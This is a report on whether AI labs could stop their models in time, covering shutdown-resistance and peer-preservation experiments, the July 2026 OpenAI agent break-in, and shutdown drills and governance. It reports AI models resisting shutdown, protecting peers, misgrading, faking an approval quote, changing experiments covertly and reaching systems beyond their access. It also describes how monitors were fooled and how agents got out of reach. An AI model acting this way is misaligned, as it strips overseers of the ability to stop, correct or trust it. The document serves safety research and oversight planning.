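A small replication helps to separate the effect of the prompt's wording from that of the test environment. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot tested o4-mini using Palisade's code and measure. When the system prompt told the model to allow shutdown, it resisted in about 15 of 100 runs. Palisade had found resistance in 23.4% of 1,000 runs, and chance could just about explain the difference. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, the model never resisted in 100 runs.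 So DeepMind's result did not depend on its environment or its stricter measure. But the replication covered only one model, and finding no resistance in 100 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

One reader of Palisade's results proposed a third explanation. Reasoning models train on tasks with checkable answers, so they may act as if a hidden grader will always score the task they are working on. To test this, the reader rewrote the prompt so that after a shutdown notice the model earned points for shutting down and none for solving maths problems. Resistance fell to at most 1 run in 100 for o3, o4-mini and codex-mini. Adding a warning that the model would never run again raised it to at most 2 in 100.

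These results are good evidence against a strong drive to survive in the models tested. Gemini never resisted when it learned that a newer model would replace it, although a model with such a drive should have. Palisade's warning about survival increased resistance, but under less explicit instructions. This environment is too sensitive to wording to measure a weak preference for continuing, so one remains possible, as the DeepMind researchers acknowledge.

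Thorstad, who is assessing whether Palisade's findings support arguments for existential catastrophe, discounts them more heavily. He objects that they come from a single task with no serious harm at stake and that the problem lies largely with Grok 4. The last objection holds when the instructions are in the user's message, but it is less convincing when they are in the system prompt, where o4-mini still resisted in nearly a quarter of Palisade's trials.

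For a lab that wants to stop its agents, though, the motive matters less than the behaviour. Many people give those agents instructions, and few will carefully explain how to handle shutdown when they ask for a bug fix. The trials with vague instructions may therefore be closer to real work than those with precise ones. A critic of DeepMind's analysis added that obeying a clear order may show only that the order outweighed the model's reasons for continuing. More training on long tasks could strengthen those reasons, so a reassuring result from 2025 is weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 will behave.

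### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether a model would accept the shutdown of another model. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz released it as a working paper in March and later presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They gave eight models a job at a fictional company, either grading another model's work or managing the server that held that model's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown.

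Nobody asked the models to prevent the other model's shutdown. They only learned, from a company file or a stored memory, how well they had worked with it. The researchers measured how often a model misreported the grade, disabled the shutdown mechanism, moved the weights elsewhere, or behaved well only when it believed someone was watching.

All eight models did at least some of these things. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. The behaviour was strongest towards cooperative peers but also occurred with uncooperative ones.

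Models also resisted their own shutdown more often when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a similar effect in a separate experiment, with self-preservation rising from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. A lab that tests each agent alone could badly underestimate how often agents in a group would resist shutdown.

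These experiments may overstate the size of the effects. Google DeepMind reported in early March that blackmail and similar behaviour in earlier self-preservation experiments came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. The behaviour almost vanished without such language, which is rare in business use. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that its prompts contained no language of that kind. But the prompts did put the model in an artificial situation where honest work always led to a shutdown.

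An outside replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026), tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but had too few runs to confirm its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers then reran Gemini 3 Flash in their unchanged setup and also got results that differed from their published ones. The replicators suspect that Google had changed the model behind its public interface.

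In another version of the test, the replicators replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Models protected the human about as often as they had protected the AI. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that Potter and colleagues had suggested several possible causes, including "something resembling AI solidarity" and a general aversion to harming others. The result with the human employee is evidence against solidarity and fits the general aversion better, though it does not establish the cause.

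Either explanation is a problem for a lab that uses AI to monitor its other agents. If a monitoring model inflates a grade or withholds a warning because the consequence seems harsh, the people in charge may never learn that they need to stop anything. They would then not give the order to stop, even if every agent would have obeyed it.

### What labs report about current models

Most of the models in these experiments are now several generations old, and the labs' own documents contain little newer evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists no separate shutdown test. The nearest measure is a score for unprompted self-preservation in the company's automated behavioural audit. In that audit, one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a third model scores the results.

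It is hard to tell from this score how often the model resists shutdown, because Anthropic averages it over all the sessions, including many that have nothing to do with shutdown. If only 41 of the 4,100 sessions threatened the model with shutdown, and it got the maximum resistance score of 10 in every one, the average would rise by at most 0.1. Anthropic also says the audit may miss problems in very long sessions and in work with other agents, two of the settings where shutdown matters most.

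Anthropic monitored real internal work and found behaviour that resembles Palisade's result. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Fable 5.1 got around a restriction to achieve some version of the user's goal. In one case, a check required the user's approval before a destructive operation, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic saw no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own in these cases. But an agent that treats an approval check as an obstacle to its task might treat a shutdown order the same way.

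OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a related test, which used difficult or impossible tasks. This is encouraging, but a model could stay within its target and still not stop on command.

Outside tests of newer models show that some still override decisions they object to. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a fictional AI lab that was about to run a training experiment despite the model's objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them. Ten other models never interfered covertly across 200 runs in total, although many changed or blocked the experiment without permission and told the team. The test measures whether models accept a human decision, not whether they accept shutdown, because nobody ordered them to stop.

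### A shutdown test that a lab can repeat

To track shutdown behaviour over time, a lab needs its own test that it can repeat on every model. The lab can base most of the design on the experiments above.

The scenarios should resemble the agents' real work. Maths problems are easy to run, but a lab mostly needs to know what happens when it stops an agent three days into a research project or halfway through a change to the codebase. It could build such scenarios from past tasks, as OpenAI has done for other alignment tests, and insert a shutdown order at different points. Some scenarios should include other agents, and in some the model should be told to stop one of them. The order should look genuine, since the lab doesn't want agents that stop for anyone who messages them.

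Most of the scenarios have to stay fixed so that results are comparable. But if a lab also trained its models on them, it would soon be measuring how well the models had learned the test, so it should keep some scenarios out of training and replace those from time to time. In September OpenAI revised Astra's system card to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training.

Each scenario then needs several strengths of instruction:

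- The prompt does not mention shutdown.
- It asks the model to allow shutdown.
- It asks the model to allow shutdown even if the task is unfinished.
- It gives shutdown priority over every other instruction and explains how to comply.

Testing a model without mentioning shutdown shows what happens when staff forget to mention it, and testing it with clear instructions to allow shutdown shows whether such instructions can fix the problem. The lab should record whether the instruction was in the system prompt or the user's message. It should also include a version where the shutdown order comes after the task is finished. If a model doesn't comply even then, the conflict with its task can't be the reason, and the test itself may be faulty.

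The log should separate models that stop at once from those that delay, refuse openly or try to interfere, even if the attempt fails, because a single count of successful resistance would miss these differences. A program should score these outcomes from the state of the system wherever possible, because an AI judge's own preferences may affect its labels. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to label transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When the prompt said that a truthful label would help train this behaviour away, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt said that the wrong label would do so, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. A judge biased against shutdown could distort a shutdown test in the same way.

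Ten scenarios with four strengths of instruction, each with and without other agents present, make 80 combinations. If a model shows no resistance in 300 runs of one combination, the rule of three puts the upper bound on its resistance rate there at about 1%. The full test at 300 runs per combination therefore takes 24,000 runs. A bound of 5% needs 60 runs per combination, or 4,800 in all. A lab could run the shorter test at each checkpoint during training and the full one before wide internal use.

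The lab should report the worst combination as well as the average. If a model resisted in all 300 runs of one combination and in none of the others, its average resistance rate would be only 1.25%. Harder scenarios can also reveal more misbehaviour. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a red-teaming auditor.

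Repeating the test at each checkpoint can show when a change in training altered a model's behaviour, if the test covers enough kinds of behaviour. Researchers who replicated the peer study tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of post-training. Its total rate of misbehaviour, summed over four categories, stayed roughly level at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. But the rate of moving another model's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A lab that tracked only the moving of weights would have recorded a clear improvement. The amount of reasoning also has to stay constant between tests, because more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more and GPT-5.2 protect them less.

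### Why a low rate does not show that a lab could stop the model

A low rate of resistance is evidence of what a model tends to do in situations like those in the test. The model may behave differently elsewhere, especially if it recognised the test. Nor is a low rate evidence that the model would be unable to resist. Grok 4's resistance fell from around 90% to 2% when the researchers changed its instructions, but the model was the same and could have got past the shutdown mechanism just as easily as before.

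A weak model may also have a low resistance rate because it tries to resist and fails. If the lab counts only successful attempts, a more capable successor with the same inclination would appear much more resistant. Recording failed attempts helps to distinguish inclination from ability, though a model that finds no way to resist may not try at all.

The lab tests separately whether a model is able to escape its control, by instructing it to break out. If the model succeeds, the lab can stop it only as long as the model is willing to be stopped. New training, an unusual instruction or a thief with a copy of the weights could change that willingness without making the model more capable.

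## Could a lab stop its systems in time, and how near is it to losing that ability?

A lab may have willing models and a working stop order and still act too late. The shutdown margin is the time left over after staff have noticed a problem, decided to act and stopped the system:

margin = time until out of reach − (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

The margin is the time a system would need to get out of reach minus the time the lab would need to stop it, both counted from the first step of the misbehaviour. A system is out of reach once the responsible people can no longer stop every copy, for instance because one is running on computers they can't find or don't control. If agents would need 12 hours to get out of reach, and the lab would take 2 hours to notice, 1 to decide and 3 to stop them, the margin is 6 hours. A negative margin means that at least one copy is out of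 reach before the lab has finished stopping them.

### The July 2026 stop at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates and times (in UTC) to work out how late the company was:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. |
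| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the run does not need to stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain access to the internet. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems. |
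| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing who caused it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the test runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the test completely and connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. |
| 23 July | Staff report that everything using that family of models has shut down. |
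| 29 July | OpenAI finds another snapshot from the family still in use and shuts it down. |

The agents were still running inside OpenAI's own tests when responders stopped them, so this incident can't show how long they would have needed to get out of reach. But the same sum works for an earlier deadline, the break-in at Hugging Face. After regaining internet access, the agents took 76.5 hours to obtain the first secrets. OpenAI's alert came after 276 hours, and responders began to stop the runs about 5.5 hours later:

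76.5 − (276 + 5.5) = −205 hours

OpenAI began to stop the runs about eight and a half days too late. Hugging Face had to end the intrusion itself, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies made contact.

Most of the delay came from being slow to notice the problem, but OpenAI had missed earlier chances. An alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and staff understood roughly what had caused it but decided not to stop the run. They did act on 5 July, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. A stop gains little time if the lab restarts before it understands what went wrong. The leaders handling the July response did not know how significant the communication between agents was, although another team had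 seen signs of it in May.

Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert of 19 July, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. They also gained administrator control of a research cluster that day. Agents with this kind of access might be able to obstruct the people trying to stop them, which suggests a tighter deadline for stopping them. If the deadline was the moment they read the secrets, OpenAI missed it by nearly three hours. OpenAI still managed to stop the agents, perhaps because they were looking for test answers and not trying to stay running.

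### What stopped and what kept running

On 20 July OpenAI shut down its training container service, which gives agents isolated computers for running code, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. According to OpenAI's August account, the company also paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then decided, workload by workload, what could resume.

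For two weeks OpenAI did no reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as did other research and work on customer products. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

This is good evidence that OpenAI can halt an important class of work and will accept a real loss to do so, but much weaker evidence that it could halt everything. The model that did most of the damage was also a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so giving it up was a smaller loss than withdrawing a product would have been.

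The timings of the stop come from OpenAI, although outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the June alert, the 5 July response and the entire final stop.

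### Would the new rules have been fast enough?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Responders who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Together, these changes would have left at least 23.5 hours to stop the agents. That would probably have been enough to stop the test, since in July responders began stopping the test runs about 5.5 hours after the alert and had blocked new ones by the next day. Shutting down everything that used the model family took about four days, and even then they missed a snapshot. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task, which should make such a shutdown faster.

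On 19 July, the new rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

There are reasons to doubt the claim about the earlier alert. OpenAI had used its investigation of the incident to make its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in it, so the same incident is an easier test than a new one would be. An earlier alert also helps only if staff act on it, and those who saw the June alert found an explanation for it and let the run continue. Under the new rule, staff would have to show that nothing was wrong, so a familiar explanation should no longer be enough.

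People can get that judgement wrong too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. A lab should record how many dismissed alerts later turn out to be real. It also has to keep false alarms rare. At up to 30 minutes each, a hundred false alarms a day would take up to 50 hours of staff time daily, and tired responders would probably start dismissing alerts faster.

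OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert. The company eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, which would remove the delay while people decide but make false alarms more disruptive.

### A false police tip and an 81-day delay

Anthropic's October 2026 report concerned much smaller actions that took longer to come to light. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

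The harm was slight, but the delay was far longer than OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents attracted attention by taking over accounts and causing an outage, while a single web form submission looks like ordinary traffic. Anthropic said in August that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and had done so after the fact. If a lab reviews 5% of transcripts at random, it will miss a single incident at least 95% of the time.

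The deadline was also much shorter. A false tip does its harm once the model submits the form, perhaps seconds after starting to fill it in. No person can notice, decide and act that quickly, so the margin is negative. The lab has to block the action automatically or deny the model access.

Anthropic has done some of both. Since the summer, a classifier has monitored its internal cyber evaluations for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have caught the false tip, because that model's task was to use web pages. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company went further in October and cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

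Anthropic has had more success with training, where a lab can often undo problems it didn't prevent in time. In February it saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to exploit flaws in its training tasks. It went back to a snapshot of the model from three days earlier, fixed the tasks and resumed training. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, and flagged more than 10% of them for repair. But restoring a snapshot can't reverse a model's actions outside the lab, such as sending a message to the police.

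### How to measure each part

A timed drill is the most direct way to measure a lab's response. A small team stages an incident without warning the responders, using either a model told what to do or a person playing the model, and records when each step happens.

Here are three drills with invented figures, in hours. In each, agents would need 12 hours to get out of reach:

| | Weekday afternoon | Sunday, 5 a.m. | One agent missing from the lab's list |
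|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Decide | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Stop the last agent | 2 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Margin | 9 | 6 | −19 |

The lab should report the worst result, since one missed agent can undo an otherwise fast response. The Sunday drill is realistic because OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the last reached the company at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco.

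**Time until out of reach.** The lab can run its break-out tests on its strongest model, without safeguards and in a sealed replica of its systems, and record how long each stage takes. The fastest attempt matters most, because a single escape is enough to put a model out of reach. Even the fastest attempt may overestimate how much time the lab would have, because agents doing real work get many more attempts. In July, such agents also shared discoveries across separate runs, which a test of one agent would not reproduce.

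The **time to notice** an attack may have no upper limit, because monitoring may never catch it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in every run. An average detection time would be misleading because it would leave out the missed attacks, so the lab should also report the share of staged attacks it stops before the deadline.

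Monitors can also fail under attack. METR reports that one of its researchers disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitoring with modest effort while testing it from inside the company for three weeks. But the monitors did not cover the researcher's own notes and brainstorming. If they had, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so METR thought the same attack would be very hard for models of early 2026.

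**Time to decide.** For every hour of the week, the lab can count the people on duty who may order a stop without asking anyone else, and use drills to measure how long they take to do so. OpenAI now lets the responders it pages end the relevant experiments, and says it is clarifying who may pause work and who may approve a restart. The events of 5 to 8 July show that the power to approve a restart matters as much as the power to pause work.

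To stop its systems in time, a lab first has to know what is running. It can check its inventory against an independent source, such as a scan of randomly chosen machines. If the scan finds 200 agents and 190 of them are on the list, the list covers about 95% of running agents. A list of 950 agents would then be missing roughly 50. The number missing would be higher if some agents can hide from both the list and the scan.

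The drill should measure revoking credentials separately from halting processes. On 19 July the agents created an administrator account at 16:48, and responders deleted it at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they had begun stopping the runs. The drill should also check whether agents can issue themselves new credentials. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt anything from one request to a company's whole account and then blocks the credentials the agents need. The company says the stop order holds even if an agent tries to evade it, and a customer could test that claim with a similar drill.

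A more drastic design would make systems stop by default. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that need valid authorisation to run. If the authorisation expired every hour, agents on those chips would stop within an hour even if nobody could send a shutdown order. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need stronger protection against sophisticated attacks.

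For each size of stop, from one test to the whole company, the lab can list which services would go down and what an hour without them would cost. The list has to include the tools used to respond to an incident. If AI models monitor the agents and review code, stopping every copy of those models removes some of these tools. Hugging Face used open-source models to investigate the July attack. An older model that a lab keeps ready for essential services could be used for the same purpose if it runs on separate machines.

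### What lies beyond the deadline

Missing the deadline does not always lead to catastrophe. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They then proposed three grades of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
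- Bounded loss of control causes great damage. People can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The July incident looks like a deviation. It was serious for Hugging Face, but the companies contained it within weeks. If a copy had got out of reach and begun causing major damage, it could have become bounded loss of control, and the lab would have needed help from governments, cloud companies and the owners of the machines. Stix and colleagues recommend preparing broad emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

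The grades are a poor fit for one important case, an escaped copy that has done no harm yet but might be very hard to stop. It's too hard to contain to count as a deviation, and it hasn't caused the damage that defines the other two grades. Yet stopping it may only get harder. For its own record, a lab should therefore count any copy it can't stop as a missed deadline, whether or not it has caused harm.

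### How long the margin might last

The small rogue deployments that METR considered plausible in early 2026 would not have survived a determined shutdown effort. This suggests the four companies it assessed still had a margin then, though METR did not measure it in hours. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It does not appear to have published a second round by early December. METR's investigation of the July incident and its assessment of research speed at Anthropic are more recent, but neither tested whether a company could shut down a hidden deployment.

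A margin measured with today's model is weak evidence about the margin with the next model, which may escape faster and hide better. An experimental model was behind most of the July attack, so a lab that tested only its released models would have measured the wrong system. A lab also can't count on another fairly harmless failure to show that its estimate is wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests that it might be the last.

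The objection applies to only part of the calculation. The times to decide and to stop depend mostly on staff and tools, so they should carry over to a new model unless that model can interfere with the response. The time to notice and the time the model takes to get out of reach depend heavily on the model, so a lab should measure both again on an early snapshot, before staff use the model widely. If the model may be concealing its ability, the lab should treat the measured time to get out of reach as an upper limit.

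Repeated measurements also allow a rough forecast. Suppose the time until out of reach is *T*, the lab's total response time is *R*, and *T* halves every *D* months. The margin reaches zero after

D × log₂(T/R) months

If *T* is 12 hours, *R* is 3 hours and *D* is 4 months, the lab has 8 months. Cutting the response to 1.5 hours would add another 4. If escape times halve every 2 months instead, the lab has only 4 months, and the same improvement would add only 2. Nobody has published a measured value for *D*, and one unusually strong model could shorten the escape time by several halvings at once. The formula also fails if a model learns to avoid detection, because *R* then has no limit.

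The lab can lengthen *T* as well as shorten *R*. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the resources and permissions that its task requires. An agent with fewer permissions has to get past more obstacles to reach the outside world, and a monitor could notice it at each one. Such limits may slow the lab's research, so the lab will be tempted to relax them when the margin looks comfortable.

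No frontier lab appears to publish a shutdown margin. OpenAI comes closest. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning behaviour, and it gives responders another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Its July timeline also lets outsiders calculate how late it was. But without an estimate of how quickly OpenAI could lose the ability to shut down its current models, nobody outside the company can tell whether an hour is fast enough.

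## Who sees the numbers, and what do they oblige a lab to do?

A measurement can slow a lab down only if someone with the authority to act on it sees it. Even when reporting works, the board sees less detail than the evaluation team, and governments and the public see much less than the board.

### From the evaluation team to the board

The main labs' safety frameworks describe who handles results that bear on a capability threshold. At OpenAI, results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff panel that reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The panel makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board's safety committee can ask for information, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate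 body that elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind has used internal councils, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence.

These arrangements exist for threshold decisions. The board might never hear about a slow shutdown drill or a drop in the share of code that experts review, because none of the frameworks makes either a threshold. Directors could learn that a model had become more dangerous but not that the company had become slower to stop it. A board can fix this by asking every quarter for the capability scores, the worst drill result and the current review rate.

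California's SB 53 gives staff at the largest developers another way to reach the board. These companies must run an anonymous channel for employees who believe that the company's work poses a catastrophic danger, and directors must see the disclosures and the company's responses at least once a quarter.

Someone independent should check a figure before the board relies on it. The EU Code of Practice calls for companies to give this job to a person or team, such as a chief audit executive, separate from the people who take the risks. None of the three labs publishes what its internal auditors find about its safety indicators.

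### What outside evaluators can examine

Outside evaluators mostly work on terms that the lab has accepted. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes the terms of METR's investigation of the July incident at OpenAI. The investigators took no payment and agreed beforehand to answer seven questions. OpenAI had the right to redact their account, but the investigators said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

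An "audit" can also mean much less than an investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the standard covers whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand their work. They contrast it with a proposal by Brundage and colleagues (2026) for four levels of assurance, which from the second level up would require months of deep access, including interviews with staff about how processes work in practice. METR's six days at OpenAI fall far short of that. Its eleven weeks at Anthropic come closer, though METR spent them mainly studying the speed of research.

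Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes that the law require this of every frontier company. Evaluators with a legal right to be there could criticise a lab without risking their future access.

### What the law requires for internal models

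SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

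The companies also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment they make of that internal risk. The public does not see these summaries because they are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model only when they make it available to someone outside the company, so the public may get no information about a model used only internally, even if the state gets a summary.

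New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed its own act in 2026. The EU's AI Office receives reports from companies that sign the Code of Practice. Charnock and colleagues list SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code among the rules that call for private periodic reports, and they designed their questions about internal models partly to provide material for those reports.

| | What officials receive | Deadline for reporting an incident | Largest penalty |
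|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summaries of any assessment of internal risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Private periodic reports | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
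| EU Code | A report before a model goes on the market, with updates at least every six months for the most capable ones | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | For breaches of the underlying AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Code's reports cover models that companies put on the EU market, so they may not cover a purely internal model such as Anthropic's Model 2.

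The definitions of an incident also leave a gap. Suppose a model copies itself to a computer outside the lab and has not yet hurt anyone. If the EU Code covers the model, the company would have five days to report this, because the Code's list of serious incidents includes a model's exfiltration of its own weights. Under SB 53, theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The developer would otherwise have to report the escape only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An escaped copy is easiest to stop early, so requiring a report only after an injury could delay the response.

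None of these rules sets a score or level of risk at which development must stop. SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, so the duty is only as precise as the company's framework. If that framework leaves a decision to the company's overall judgement, a prosecutor will find it hard to show that the company broke the framework.

### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general), as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. The accord has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, and the signatories called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary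 controls*.

The companies did not agree on dates until December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

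The controls respond to the summer's incidents. The White House says they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But a company can meet all the December deadlines by appointing a team, signing a contract and publishing a plan. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published milestones also do not specify how thorough the audits should be, or require a company to demonstrate that it could stop its models.

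The accord would be worth much more if the January standards included figures that an auditor could check. A standard such as "monitor agents appropriately" gives an auditor little to test. If the standard instead required companies to monitor 99% of agent activity and run a shutdown drill every quarter, an auditor could find a company in breach.

### Decisions in the autumn of 2026

Labs have held models back without any law requiring it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The case is evidence that a model's behaviour can stop a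 release, even when its abilities alone would not. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic acted earlier in development. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), it did so because it had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, and that it has also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

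Anthropic also introduced a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen it. He recommends that a federal law start with 60 to 90 days.

How much time do these measures buy? Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. Its model suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The waiting periods have larger effects, provided that they stay in place throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

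| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. Lifland also assumes that the longer waiting period begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

It may seem odd that a 14-day wait does more than a six-week delay. But Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the next training run can use whatever the company discovers in the meantime. A waiting period also applies again to each new model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. If the lab works at the old speed for 14 days, it loses

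14 × (1 − 1/1.5) ≈ 4.7 days

of work at the new speed. Three models in a row would cost it 14 days. If each model doubled the speed of research, the same three waits would cost 21 days, so the rule has more effect when AI is accelerating research the most.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

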